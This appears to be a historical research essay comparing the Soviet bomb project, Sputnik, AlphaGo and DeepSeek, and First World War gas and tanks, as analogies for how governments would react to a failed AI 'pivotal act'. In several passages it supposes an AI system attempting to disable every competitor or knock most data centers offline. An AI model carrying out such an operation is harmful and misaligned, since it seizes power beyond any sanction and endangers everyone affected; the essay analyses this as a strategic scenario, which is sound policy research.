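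Most of the miners were there because in August 1945 nobody in Moscow knew where the uranium would come from. A mine in Tajikistan was supposed to supply only four tons of uranium salts a year. In Germany, Khariton and a colleague had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated brought the first experimental reactor forward by a year. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project, had tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands and claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 percent of the supply. He underestimated how much more there was to find. Governments that hope to prevent a race by restricting the supply of AI chips have a better chance, because states can't get advanced chips by prospecting.

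The program still missed its deadlines. Kurchatov at first promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, and a resolution of June 1946 called for a test of the plutonium bomb by 1 January 1948, but the test came twenty months later than that. Engineers had to shut down the first plutonium production reactor for a year, and the uranium plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The Soviets succeeded quickly enough to alarm the Americans, but much later than Soviet leaders had expected.

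### What the spies and the Smyth Report supplied

The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to be quick. They had the design from espionage, not from Hiroshima. In October 1945 Soviet intelligence sent Beria a detailed technical description of the plutonium bomb. Kramer notes that it drew on material Fuchs had supplied in June and September. The June material reached Soviet agents before any atomic bomb had exploded.

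Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so Fuchs and the other spies would have saved it two or three years. They could not save more because the physicists had to check everything they received. Goncharov and colleagues point out that the scientists tested the stolen design only after a full cycle of their own experiments and calculations. Secrecy caused further duplication because Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research instead, and acquired a reputation for brilliant intuition.

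The Smyth Report, the official history of the American project, contained less detail than Fuchs's material, but far more people could read it. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote the report, and the US government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). Groves let Smyth outline which methods of making bomb material had worked, because he thought newspapers would soon reveal that much anyway. Critics objected at the time that the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who had it could work out the details.

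The Soviet government published a Russian translation of the book, and the future novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn read a copy in a labor camp. Kurchatov already had the spies' reports, so the book was probably most useful to him as something he could show to engineers who were not allowed to see those reports. It also gave him independent confirmation from the American government, which must have helped with a superior who suspected disinformation.

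The Soviet translators of the Smyth Report read it very closely. The first American edition included a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working, and censors removed that sentence from the second. The Russian edition was presented as based on the second American edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that it contained the missing sentence.

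### Belief and priority

The bombing of Hiroshima had much more effect on Stalin than four years of intelligence about the bomb. Most of the reports he had received were accurate, and they should have made him nearly certain that the bomb would work. Yet the Soviet project grew several hundredfold after the bombing. Perhaps Stalin had never really believed his spies, as the stories about disinformation suggest. Or perhaps he had believed them but did not act until he saw what the bomb did to a city and to Japan's will to fight. The documents do not show which explanation is right.

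The project would probably have expanded somewhat without Hiroshima, because the end of the war in 1945 freed money and workers that the government could not have spared in 1943. But Kurchatov and Beria requested only 400 people just as the war in Europe was ending, so peace alone had not led them to consider employing hundreds of thousands.

### Refusing to look frightened

In public, the Soviet government played down the bombings. Soviet newspapers reported them briefly and dryly, according to Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR reacted to the atomic bombings of Japan*. In 1946 Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. His negotiators put atomic energy at the bottom of the agenda for talks, though Western governments wanted it at the top.

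This was deliberate. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union had two priorities, to build a bomb as quickly as possible and meanwhile to deny the United States any diplomatic benefit from its own. Stalin criticized Molotov for being too soft with the Western powers, arguing that they would keep making threats if they thought threats would work. He also knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had. They had nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948, far too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union.

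Soviet toughness, above all the blockade of Berlin in 1948, hurt the Soviet Union by helping to persuade Western governments to form NATO. The Soviet reaction also shows that public statements can mislead observers about whether a rival has started to race. An observer who relied on what Stalin said in 1946 would have concluded that he was hardly interested in the bomb.

### Without Hiroshima

Historians have mostly asked whether frankness with Stalin could have prevented the race. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted Western leaders to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it and to treat it as a common danger. Holloway sympathized with Bohr when he began his research but came to doubt his view. He now thinks that a frank statement at Potsdam might have made relations less hostile, but that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway because he feared the American monopoly.

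That answers whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb, but not how fast. The Soviet path to the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, gives some idea of what might have happened if the Americans had tested an atomic bomb in the desert and never used it. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an American concept for a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet leadership set up two study groups. In the summer of 1949 the physicists recommended going ahead, but Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb. Within about four weeks, Stalin had signed two decrees to do the same.

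The Americans tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, with a force of ten million tons of TNT. Soviet officials did not know how powerful it was, or even whether it was a hydrogen bomb, and paid it only limited attention. A public announcement about the weapon, made before it existed, had more effect in Moscow than this test. Beria had been busy with the first atomic test in the summer of 1949, which may explain part of the delay. But the pattern matches that of 1941 to 1945, when secret reports led to studies and a public event led to a crash program. If the Americans had only tested an atomic bomb in secret in 1945, the Soviet Union would probably still have built one with Fuchs's help, but it would have started in earnest later. How much later is guesswork, since the estimate of 1951 or 1952 is for a Soviet Union that had seen Hiroshima but had no spies.

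A bomb that fell on Japan and failed to explode would be a closer parallel to a failed AI operation than Hiroshima. If the desert test had already succeeded, Fuchs could have told Moscow that the design was sound and only one weapon had failed, and Stalin might have reacted much as he did. If the test had failed too, Beria's theory that the project was a trap to make the Soviet Union waste resources would have seemed more plausible. The German physicists at Farm Hall had at first dismissed even the announcement of a success. But the Americans would plainly have spent a fortune on the weapon and tried to use it, which would have been hard to explain as a bluff. The Soviet reaction would have depended heavily on inside information about why the bomb had failed. Similarly, a government with a spy inside an AI company would learn much more from that company's failed operation than one that saw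 only the damage.

### From Hiroshima to a failed AI operation

Stalin raced to build the atomic bomb even though, according to Holloway, Soviet military planners did not regard atomic bombs as decisive and treated them as bigger versions of ordinary ones. Stalin also did not expect an American attack soon, since he thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away. He raced because he would not let a rival be the only one to have the weapon and use it to put pressure on him. In this respect the Soviet case supports the argument about a race more strongly than its proponents claim, because they assume that a government must first conclude that AI can be decisive. If an AI system tried to disable every competitor and failed, a government could still race to build its own because it thought the next version would give its owner a great deal of leverage.

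However, the bomb clearly worked at Hiroshima, whereas a failed operation would provide partial and disputed evidence. When Stalin had only evidence of that kind, he ignored it or underfunded the work that followed from it. A near miss that took most of the world's data centers offline might be visible enough to affect leaders as Hiroshima did. An exposed plan would be more like the stolen British report of 1941, which nobody in Moscow acted on.

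The bomb also belonged to a state, the United States, which had an army in Europe and a quarrel with Moscow over Poland, so Stalin knew whom he had to match and what they might demand of him. If a company attempted a pivotal act, other governments would first have to decide whether its own government had approved. If they thought it had, they would have much the same reason to race as Stalin had. Otherwise, they might instead press that government to shut the company down.

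Finally, scientists in several countries had understood fission since 1939, and Hiroshima showed that a working bomb could be engineered. A copy of the Nagasaki bomb was certain to work if the Soviets made it correctly. A failed AI operation would leave nothing so dependable to copy, because a government that stole the system a year later might find that the weaknesses the system had exploited were gone.

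## How the United States reacted to Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Unlike the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union had raced to copy, the satellite was not a weapon and could do little except send out a radio signal. But many Americans concluded from the launch that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of nuclear missiles able to reach their cities. It deployed only four launchers for the missile they feared. The United States had begun its own missile programs before Sputnik, but it spent heavily in response to a threat that it had greatly overestimated.

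### What the satellite showed

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal sphere that circled the Earth about every 96 minutes. Its transmitters failed after 23 days, according to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, and it fell from orbit in January 1958. The rocket, the R-7, mattered far more than the satellite because the Soviets had tested it in August as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, attributes most of the alarm to the simple inference that if the R-7 could put a satellite in orbit, it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Senator Richard Russell, a Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians had "the ultimate weapon".

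In 1957 the Soviet Union did not yet have a usable nuclear missile. Its warheads were still too big for the R-7's nose cone, and the rocket's guidance was too poor to land it reliably near a target. The R-7 was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not make small instruments or light alloys, so it had to lift heavy loads.

Sputnik was excellent evidence that the Soviet Union could build a very large rocket, but almost no evidence of how many it would deploy, because a country with one such rocket could launch a satellite as easily as a country with five hundred. Anyone who already believed that the August missile test was genuine had little reason to expect a larger missile force after Sputnik than before. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake of inferring a larger force from the satellite. He told The New York Times that some American statesmen had not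 believed in his missile, and that now only the technically ignorant could doubt it.

### What Eisenhower knew

President Eisenhower was much calmer and had better information. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, saying the launch was no surprise. American intelligence had predicted a year earlier that the Soviets would be able to launch a satellite from November 1957.

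Eisenhower also knew that the United States could have been first. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told him that the Army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit at least a year earlier. In September 1956 the Jupiter-C, a missile based on the Redstone, had climbed 682 miles. Before that flight, officials had warned Wernher von Braun, the engineer in charge, not to hide a satellite in the nose cone. The administration had given the satellite project to the Navy. The Navy's Vanguard rocket was new and had no military use, so the government could share the results with foreign scientists without slowing down its missile programs.

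Sputnik even helped Eisenhower. He wanted to fly reconnaissance satellites over the Soviet Union, and other states might have objected that a satellite violated their airspace. But Sputnik crossed almost every country, and nobody protested. NASA quotes Quarles as saying that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

Eisenhower could not say most of this in public, and what he did say was not very reassuring. In *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), he told reporters that satellites and missiles were "related only indirectly" and that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota". But he also admitted that its weight had astonished scientists and that he wished the United States were further ahead with missiles.

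The National Security Council decided to keep to the existing satellite program. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, was anxious to keep American scientists out of a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, wondered aloud whether the country could safely keep losing, and suggested aiming for a manned satellite or the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the United States could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of science. Less than four years later, his successor, John F. Kennedy, made a Moon landing a national goal.

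### A calm public and an alarmed capital

The polls do not show the national panic that popular histories often describe. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records a talk by Donald Michael, a social psychologist who had collected the polls. In one national poll, 13 percent of Americans thought their country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Gallup found that only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige.

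The public was calmer than the newspaper coverage, partly out of ignorance. In Baltimore, only about 17 percent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the immense coverage hardly changed that. In Minnesota, 65 percent thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days.

*From Sputnik I to TV-3*, by contrast, describes an almost universal furor within a week of the launch, though it quotes a Newsweek correspondent who found "massive indifference" in Boston the day after. The historian Robert Divine judged that Eisenhower was right to refuse drastic measures but failed to convince Americans that all was well. More recently, Yanek Mieczkowski has argued that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. The polls mostly support Mieczkowski, although about half the public thought their country was behind.

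Michael concluded that if anyone had suffered a trauma, it was officials in Washington. They judged the public mood by the newspapers, so they thought voters were more alarmed than they were. Many of those who raised the alarm also stood to gain from it, including Democratic politicians, defense companies that wanted contracts, and scientists who wanted grants. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, started planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. In January 1958 he told his party's senators that whoever won the race for space would have "total control over the earth", which is very close to the modern idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Senator Stuart Symington, also a Democrat, blamed Eisenhower's budget cuts.

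The reaction abroad gave Washington a better reason to worry. Within two weeks of the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded that America's allies feared a shift in the military balance and that American prestige had suffered severely.

After a failed AI operation, the government's reaction might likewise depend more on a few hundred politicians, journalists and executives than on public opinion. A president who knew the danger was exaggerated might be unable to explain why without revealing secrets.

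### The Vanguard failure

On 3 November the Soviets launched a second satellite, which weighed more than half a ton and carried a dog. The United States tried to launch its own on 6 December, but the Vanguard rocket rose about four feet from its pad in Florida, lost thrust, fell back and exploded in front of a national television audience. SpaceNews reports that the flight was planned as a test of the rocket, until public and political pressure persuaded the project's director to make it the first official launch. The explosion threw the three-pound satellite clear, and it lay near the pad with bent antennas, still transmitting. Newspapers called the failure "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", and the New York Herald Tribune advised Washington to keep quiet until it had at least a grapefruit in orbit, as Time recalls. Even before the explosion, on 5 December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told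 the National Security Council that the launch's postponement had been a disaster and had made the country a laughing-stock.

The failure increased the pressure to spend, but parts of the American response predated it. Johnson had already planned his investigation, and on 8 October Eisenhower had asked for an Army rocket as a backup, although the order did not reach von Braun's team until a month later. That rocket launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. Some accounts therefore overstate its effect, such as Astronomy's *Dec. 6, 1957* (2025), which states that the failure led to the founding of NASA, the civilian space agency.

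After Vanguard exploded, Americans concluded that they were behind and had to try harder. They didn't conclude that satellites were impossible, because two had already reached orbit. Vanguard shows how a government may react to its own failure when a rival has already succeeded. It is weaker evidence about a failed AI operation, because no earlier success would prove that such an operation could work. But if one country's attempt at decisive action came close to succeeding, and a second country then tried to match it and failed in public, the second government would probably respond as Washington did in 1957.

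### What the government created

In October 1957, according to Time's *The Race to Come*, the Eisenhower administration planned no "dollars-be-damned" crash program for missiles. But over the following year, the president and Congress created several institutions that still exist or have successors.

| Result | Date | Money | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), created to prevent further technological surprises | February 1958 | About $520 million to begin with | Separate research programs in the Army, Navy and Air Force |
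| NASA | Law signed in July 1958, opened in October | $145 million in fiscal 1959, $5.9 billion in 1966 | An aeronautics committee founded in 1915, with laboratories and about 8,000 staff |
| National Defense Education Act | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Proposals for federal student aid, already under discussion in Congress and the administration |

Sputnik gave the supporters of each measure an argument they had lacked. Members of Congress had tried for years to pass federal aid to education, and the word "defense" in the title of the new act helped them succeed. NASA was partly an old organization with a new name. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* describes it as the aeronautics committee "reborn".

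Most of NASA's later growth came only after the Soviet Union had surprised the United States more than once, so Sputnik does not explain it. The agency spent $744 million in fiscal 1961, about five times as much as two years earlier. Its spending then rose another eightfold by 1966, when it made up more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Most of that money went to the Moon program, which President Kennedy proposed in May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space.

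The missile programs were older than any of these institutions. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that the United States had begun an all-out effort on ballistic missiles after a committee under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported to him in 1955. Stalin's bomb project had likewise begun before Hiroshima. According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs at once after Sputnik. Eisenhower accepted a larger defense budget than he thought necessary, but a smaller one than his critics demanded.

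### The missile gap

The critics' main argument was the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs earlier and in much greater numbers than the United States. The Gaither Report, an influential statement of the danger, reached the National Security Council on 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of the second Soviet satellite. The government had ordered the study in April, before the first Sputnik, as part of a review of fallout shelters and civil defense, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

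The report warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy almost all of America's nuclear bombers on the ground. It recommended spending an extra $19 billion on weapons and $25 billion on civil defense over five years, according to a press account in the CIA archive. That comes to almost $9 billion a year, when the whole defense budget was roughly $40 billion. The National Security Council responded in January 1958 mainly by asking for more reports. But the report's conclusions soon leaked to the press.

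American intelligence made its most extreme forecast in December 1957 and took almost four years to discover the mistake. The figures come from the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Bird and Bird, and two declassified State Department intelligence estimates, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

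| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| Later in 1960 | By mid-1961, about 200 according to the Air Force and about 50 according to the Army and Navy |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in service (the Air Force dissented and put it at about 50) |
| October 1963, looking back | Four launchers in the field for the first type of ICBM, the R-7 |

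The analysts could watch Soviet missile tests, but they had very little evidence about production or deployment. According to the CIA history, they would have preferred not to give numbers, but military planners needed them. They also reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not prove there were none. This was sensible, since nobody had photographed most of the Soviet Union, but it meant that failing to find sites could not correct the estimate. In 1959 Khrushchev announced that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome R-7s and wait for a better missile.

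The exaggeration helped several groups. The Air Force, which would receive much of the money for a larger missile force, consistently gave the highest estimates. Opponents of the administration, including Kennedy, used the gap against Eisenhower's party before the 1960 election. Khrushchev also gained, because he could threaten the West with missiles he had not built.

Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane combined. By the following summer, analysts could see that many of the sites they had suspected were not missile sites. The gap was in America's favor by 1961, and probably by 1959. The danger was still real, because the Soviet Union had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within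 reach of Western Europe. American intelligence had estimated those correctly.

Sputnik supports only a weaker form of the claim that a demonstration can start a race on a false estimate. The United States was already building missiles, and the satellite and the false estimate made that effort larger and harder to resist. The president had access to a more accurate opinion very early. On 28 December 1957 Killian, by then his science adviser, reported that American missile progress was "impressive" and that the country was behind mainly because it had started later, according to Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*. The buildup continued after the estimate was corrected in 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

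A similar mistake about AI might last longer, because satellite photographs of data centers cannot show what the models inside can do. After a near miss, an intelligence service that found no sign of a rival's secret AI program would be in much the same position as the analysts of 1957, and its government would have the same reasons to plan for the worst.

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Commentators have often called events in AI "Sputnik moments", meaning surprises that shock a country into action. The best-known Chinese example is AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind that plays Go, a board game invented in China. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world, three games to none. Chinese authorities stopped websites from showing the second match live. Two months later, China's State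 Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, popularized the comparison with Sputnik in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018).

The order of events suggests that AlphaGo influenced Chinese policy, and there is some direct evidence that the first match did. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had deeply impressed politicians. But China had already included AI in its "Internet Plus" industrial policy in July 2015, eight months before that match. The White House also published a strategy for AI research in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to write their own. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority in Beijing and sped up a policy already in development, much as Sputnik did for education in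 the United States. The match against Ke Jie can't have had much effect, since officials could hardly have written a national plan in two months.

The American example is the reaction to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as the best American reasoning models then available to the public, and it appeared to have cost very little. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

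As in 1957, part of the shock came from a misunderstanding. Many people compared the total budgets of American companies with DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million, which was for an earlier model that R1 was built on. DeepSeek had stated that the figure covered only the final training run, not the research before it.

DeepSeek does not appear to have caused any major American policy. On 23 July 2025 the government published *Winning the AI Race*, a plan with more than 90 federal actions. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, and had given officials 180 days to write it. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a project to spend up to $500 billion on data centers, on 21 January. DeepSeek gave a useful argument to supporters of these policies, who had already prevailed.

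In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott doubts that the comparison with space applies to AI at all. The space race had clear milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon, whereas AI improves continuously and has no agreed finish line. If so, even an impressive new model may not alarm a government for long, because another appears a few weeks later. A near miss with AI would be a much more distinct event than a new model, and in that respect more like Sputnik.

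American policy on chips after DeepSeek did not suggest a frightened government. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but reversed the decision within months. In December it approved sales of the much stronger H200. Digital Spirits' *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste* points out that this came only weeks after Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its AI for hacking, and that nobody after Sputnik would have suggested giving the Soviet Union rockets. The administration responded to such criticism by arguing that selling chips would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Officials who reason this way may still believe they are in a race, but they are treating AI more as an export industry than as a weapon that will decide the world's future.

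## Poison gas and tanks in the First World War: two first uses that fell short

Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 and Britain's first use of tanks at Flers in September 1916 were only partial successes, unlike Hiroshima and Sputnik. Britain responded to the gas attack by releasing chlorine itself within five months, but Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design before the war ended in November 1918.

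### The chlorine attack at Ypres

By early 1915 the armies in France and Belgium were stuck in trench lines that ordinary weapons could not break. The French and the Germans had already experimented with irritant gases. On 31 January the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians at Bolimov, in Poland, but the weather was too cold for the gas to work. Despite this warning, the Russians still had almost no protection when the Germans attacked them with poison gas at the end of May.

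The chemist Fritz Haber persuaded the German army to try chlorine. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, in Belgium, released roughly 150 tons of the gas from 5,730 cylinders along about six kilometers of front. The wind carried it over two French divisions. Some of the men died and most of the others fled, leaving a gap 8,000 yards wide, according to History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915*. The Germans captured more than 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns.

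The German troops stopped after about three kilometers. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German commander, saw the attack mainly as a distraction from the troops he was moving to the Eastern Front, and he had no reserves ready. *The Second Battle of Ypres, 1915* adds that German commanders had thought a major breakthrough was inconceivable. Their infantry advanced slowly for fear of traps, which gave the British time to fill the gap with Canadian troops. When the Germans released more gas two days later, the Canadians improvised masks and gave up little ground. Four more gas attacks in May also failed to break the line.

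The British had known about the German preparations for several days but assumed the attempt would fail, so learning of the plan had almost no effect on them. The stolen British report on the atomic bomb similarly had no effect in Moscow in 1941.

### Retaliation at Loos

British troops got protection quickly. In June 1915 the army issued 2.5 million flannel hoods soaked in chemicals that neutralized chlorine. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, later wrote that the Germans had made "almost every possible mistake". They had chosen a gas that was easy to protect against, used too little of it, and failed to exploit their advantage.

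Britain had hoods that protected its soldiers well against gas, but it still chose to use gas itself. Sir John French, who commanded the British army in France, told the war minister that the most effective precaution would be to "turn their own weapon against them". The cabinet agreed after several meetings. British generals also saw a practical use for gas, which would sink into the deep German bunkers that shells could not reach. After watching a successful trial in August, General Douglas Haig wrote that with gas "decisive results were to be expected", and that the army should not attack at Loos, in northern France, without it.

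The British attacked at Loos on 25 September with about 5,500 cylinders, almost as many as the Germans had used at Ypres. There was hardly any wind, but the generals could not postpone the battle again. The gas helped the advance on the right. Elsewhere it drifted back or hung over the British trenches, and many cylinder connections leaked. In three days, the British suffered 2,639 casualties from their own gas, although only seven men died of it. They suffered about 59,000 casualties in the whole battle and did not break the German line.

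Britain's first gas attack also failed, arguably more badly than Germany's. In response, the army fitted rubber connections to the cylinders, trained more gas troops and tried again. Almost everyone involved blamed the wind and the equipment, and few concluded that gas was useless.

### The gas race

The historian Jürgen Renn, in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017), describes what followed as one of the first arms races to heavily involve science and industry. In France the army made the main decisions largely without the politicians, and then had to make up for a much weaker chemical industry than Germany's. The Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015) describes a parallel race to protect soldiers. In December 1915 the Germans used phosgene, a deadlier gas than chlorine, against the British,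 who had expected it and already issued a new hood. By January 1917 every British soldier had a mask with a filter.

About 1,000 scientists were working on gas warfare in Germany by the end of the war, and some 70 factories contributed to the British effort. The share of gas in artillery ammunition rose from almost nothing in 1915 to about 50 percent in the German army, 35 percent in the French and 25 percent in the British.

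Germany had the best chemical industry, but the prevailing wind in France and Belgium blew toward its trenches. Of the 220 or so attacks with gas clouds released from cylinders, the British made about 150 and the Germans about 50. Before the attack at Ypres, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, a senior German commander, had worried that the wind would let the enemy use gas more often than Germany could. Two days after the attack, the German officer Rudolf Binding predicted in his diary that the whole world would rage about the gas and "then imitate us".

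Russia also wanted to retaliate with gas, but its industry was so weak that doing so took more than a year, and all the casualties in its second gas attack were Russian. Even a government convinced of a new weapon's value can be unable to copy it quickly.

Historians disagree about how much this effort achieved. Britain's official historian, James Edmonds, wrote in 1947 that gas had "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose". Charles Foulkes, who had commanded the British gas troops, thought gas might have been decisive had the war continued into 1919. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and later scholars have accused him of exaggerating. The armies raced for more than three years over a weapon that never decided the war. Each could see that it would suffer if the enemy had a gas its own masks could not stop.

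### Tanks at Flers

Britain developed the tank to cross trenches and barbed wire under fire. The army first used it on 15 September 1916, near the villages of Flers and Courcelette, more than two months into the Battle of the Somme. Groups of two or three tanks were supposed to reach the German trenches five minutes before the infantry. Most never did, according to the counts in Fasse (2007), *Im Zeichen des „Tankdrachen“*, a German doctoral thesis on tanks and the defense against them.

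| Stage of the attack | Number of tanks |
|---|---|
| Available | 49 |
| Ready at the start | 36 (another account gives 32) |
| Reached the German front line | 27, on the highest count |
| Got ahead of the infantry | Between 9 and 22 |
| Lost to German fire or in close combat | At least 9 |

The tanks were badly underpowered, and many got stuck in shell craters or broke down. Others lost their way, and at least two fired on British troops. But four reached Flers, where one drove up the main street firing its guns, with cheering infantry behind it. The British took the village and about 4,000 prisoners that day, but they suffered heavy infantry casualties and did not break through.

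Winston Churchill, who had sponsored the first designs when he ran the navy, complained that the army had used tanks too soon and on too small a scale, and many later writers also blamed the small number. Another 25 tanks reached France just too late for the battle, and the crews fought before they had finished training. Haig, by then the British commander in France, might have achieved more by waiting. However, some of the faults would have been hard to find without a battle, and even 61 working tanks could hardly have won the war.

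The British themselves were divided about what Flers had proved. Haig ordered 1,000 more tanks, but skeptics had the order canceled. Albert Stern, an official responsible for tank production, went directly to David Lloyd George, the war minister, who restored the order. Britain knew more about tanks than any other country, yet it nearly gave up on mass-producing them within weeks of first using them.

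### What the Germans concluded

The Germans knew much less, because no tank had remained behind their lines for them to examine. By late October their reports described four different types. One was shaped like an egg and supposedly pushed itself along with a kind of paddle wheel. A regimental commander passed on a report that some 40 soldiers had climbed out of a single tank, though a tank had a crew of eight.

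Despite this, the headquarters of the German Sixth Army had sensibly concluded by 5 October that tanks had given the British some advantages, mainly through surprise, and had caused panic in places. The same day, the German high command arranged to send small guns to the Somme to fight them. Six days later it asked for German tanks but warned against overrating them. On 23 October General Erich Ludendorff, who largely directed the German war effort, asked the War Ministry to speed up their design and mass production. He said an effective anti-tank weapon was equally important.

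Fasse therefore rejects the older view that German leaders were too ignorant of technology, or too hostile to it, to take the tank seriously. Schaefer (2018), in *Predecessors of the Panzers*, also stresses how quickly the Germans began work on their own tanks. The evidence from October 1916 supports them. By the earlier Bayes' rule reasoning, the early breakdown of most of the tanks should have reassured the Germans, but they still asked for tanks within a month.

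### Why Germany built so few

The German army found a defense against tanks much sooner than it found a good design for one. In January 1917 it ordered 50 batteries of six guns each to fight tanks at close range, and assembled the guns partly from spare barrels. The next month it captured French documents indicating that a small 37-millimeter gun could stop a tank and that steel-cored bullets could pierce its armor. The Germans already had such bullets, and most of their field guns were far larger.

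The German tank, the A7V, had serious faults. Its low front tended to catch on rough ground, and its chassis could barely carry the armor. In early 1917 the army ordered 100 chassis but planned to make only ten into fighting vehicles and use the rest for transport. The office in charge of raw materials reported on 3 March that it could supply the tank program, but that any further demands would reduce the output of explosives, submarines and artillery fuses. On 15 March the high command declared the A7V not good enough as a fighting vehicle.

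The steel shortage that people often cite only partly explains why Germany had so few tanks. A German army historian who reviewed the question in 1941 concluded that raw materials had delayed tanks no more than they delayed other weapons. Fasse believes that Germany could have had more A7Vs in 1917 if the army had given them top priority. *Tanks and tank warfare*, in 1914-1918-online, similarly concludes that the A7V performed too poorly to justify the scarce labor and materials. Faced with the shortage, the high command chose submarines and shells over tanks.

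That choice made some sense because Germany was mostly defending in France in 1917, and Fasse doubts that a defending army could have done much with tanks. War History Online's *A7V* suggests the same reason for the German preference for anti-tank weapons. So the Germans had few tanks because they thought they could manage without many, not because they were blind to the tank or simply unable to build it.

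### After Cambrai

On 20 November 1917 the British attacked at Cambrai with 476 tanks, 378 of them fighting tanks, and broke into the German defenses. Although the German army had by then disbanded its special anti-tank batteries, the British lost 179 tanks on the first day, 71 of them to breakdowns and 65 to enemy fire. At the end of the month the Germans counterattacked and took back much of the ground. Cambrai was another partial success, but it was the first time the Germans had faced hundreds of tanks together.

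The Germans first used the A7V in battle on 21 March 1918, eighteen months after Flers. Five fought near Saint-Quentin that day, along with five captured British tanks. Its development had begun well over a year earlier, so Cambrai can't have been the reason for it. But during 1918 German commanders demanded tanks much more urgently, and the high command promised better models, which would not have been ready until 1919. In September 1918 one army headquarters complained that its tanks were badly designed and made of poor material, but still asked for more because they encouraged the infantry. Germany completed about twenty A7Vs, while the Allies built over 6,000 tanks.

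### Imitation or defense

The gas attack at Ypres clearly came close to a breakthrough, since it left several kilometers of the front empty for hours. The British could reasonably think that an army with reserves would do better. At Flers, the tanks helped to take a village, but infantry and artillery had already taken other villages that summer without them. This difference supports the idea that a near miss with AI would encourage imitation much more than an early breakdown would.

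Gas was also much cheaper to copy than tanks. The British needed chlorine, cylinders and a few companies of trained chemists, whereas a tank required engines, armor and factories already making other things. This fits Horowitz's theory. Developing an AI system from scratch would be more like building tanks, because it would compete for chips and power as the A7V competed for materials.

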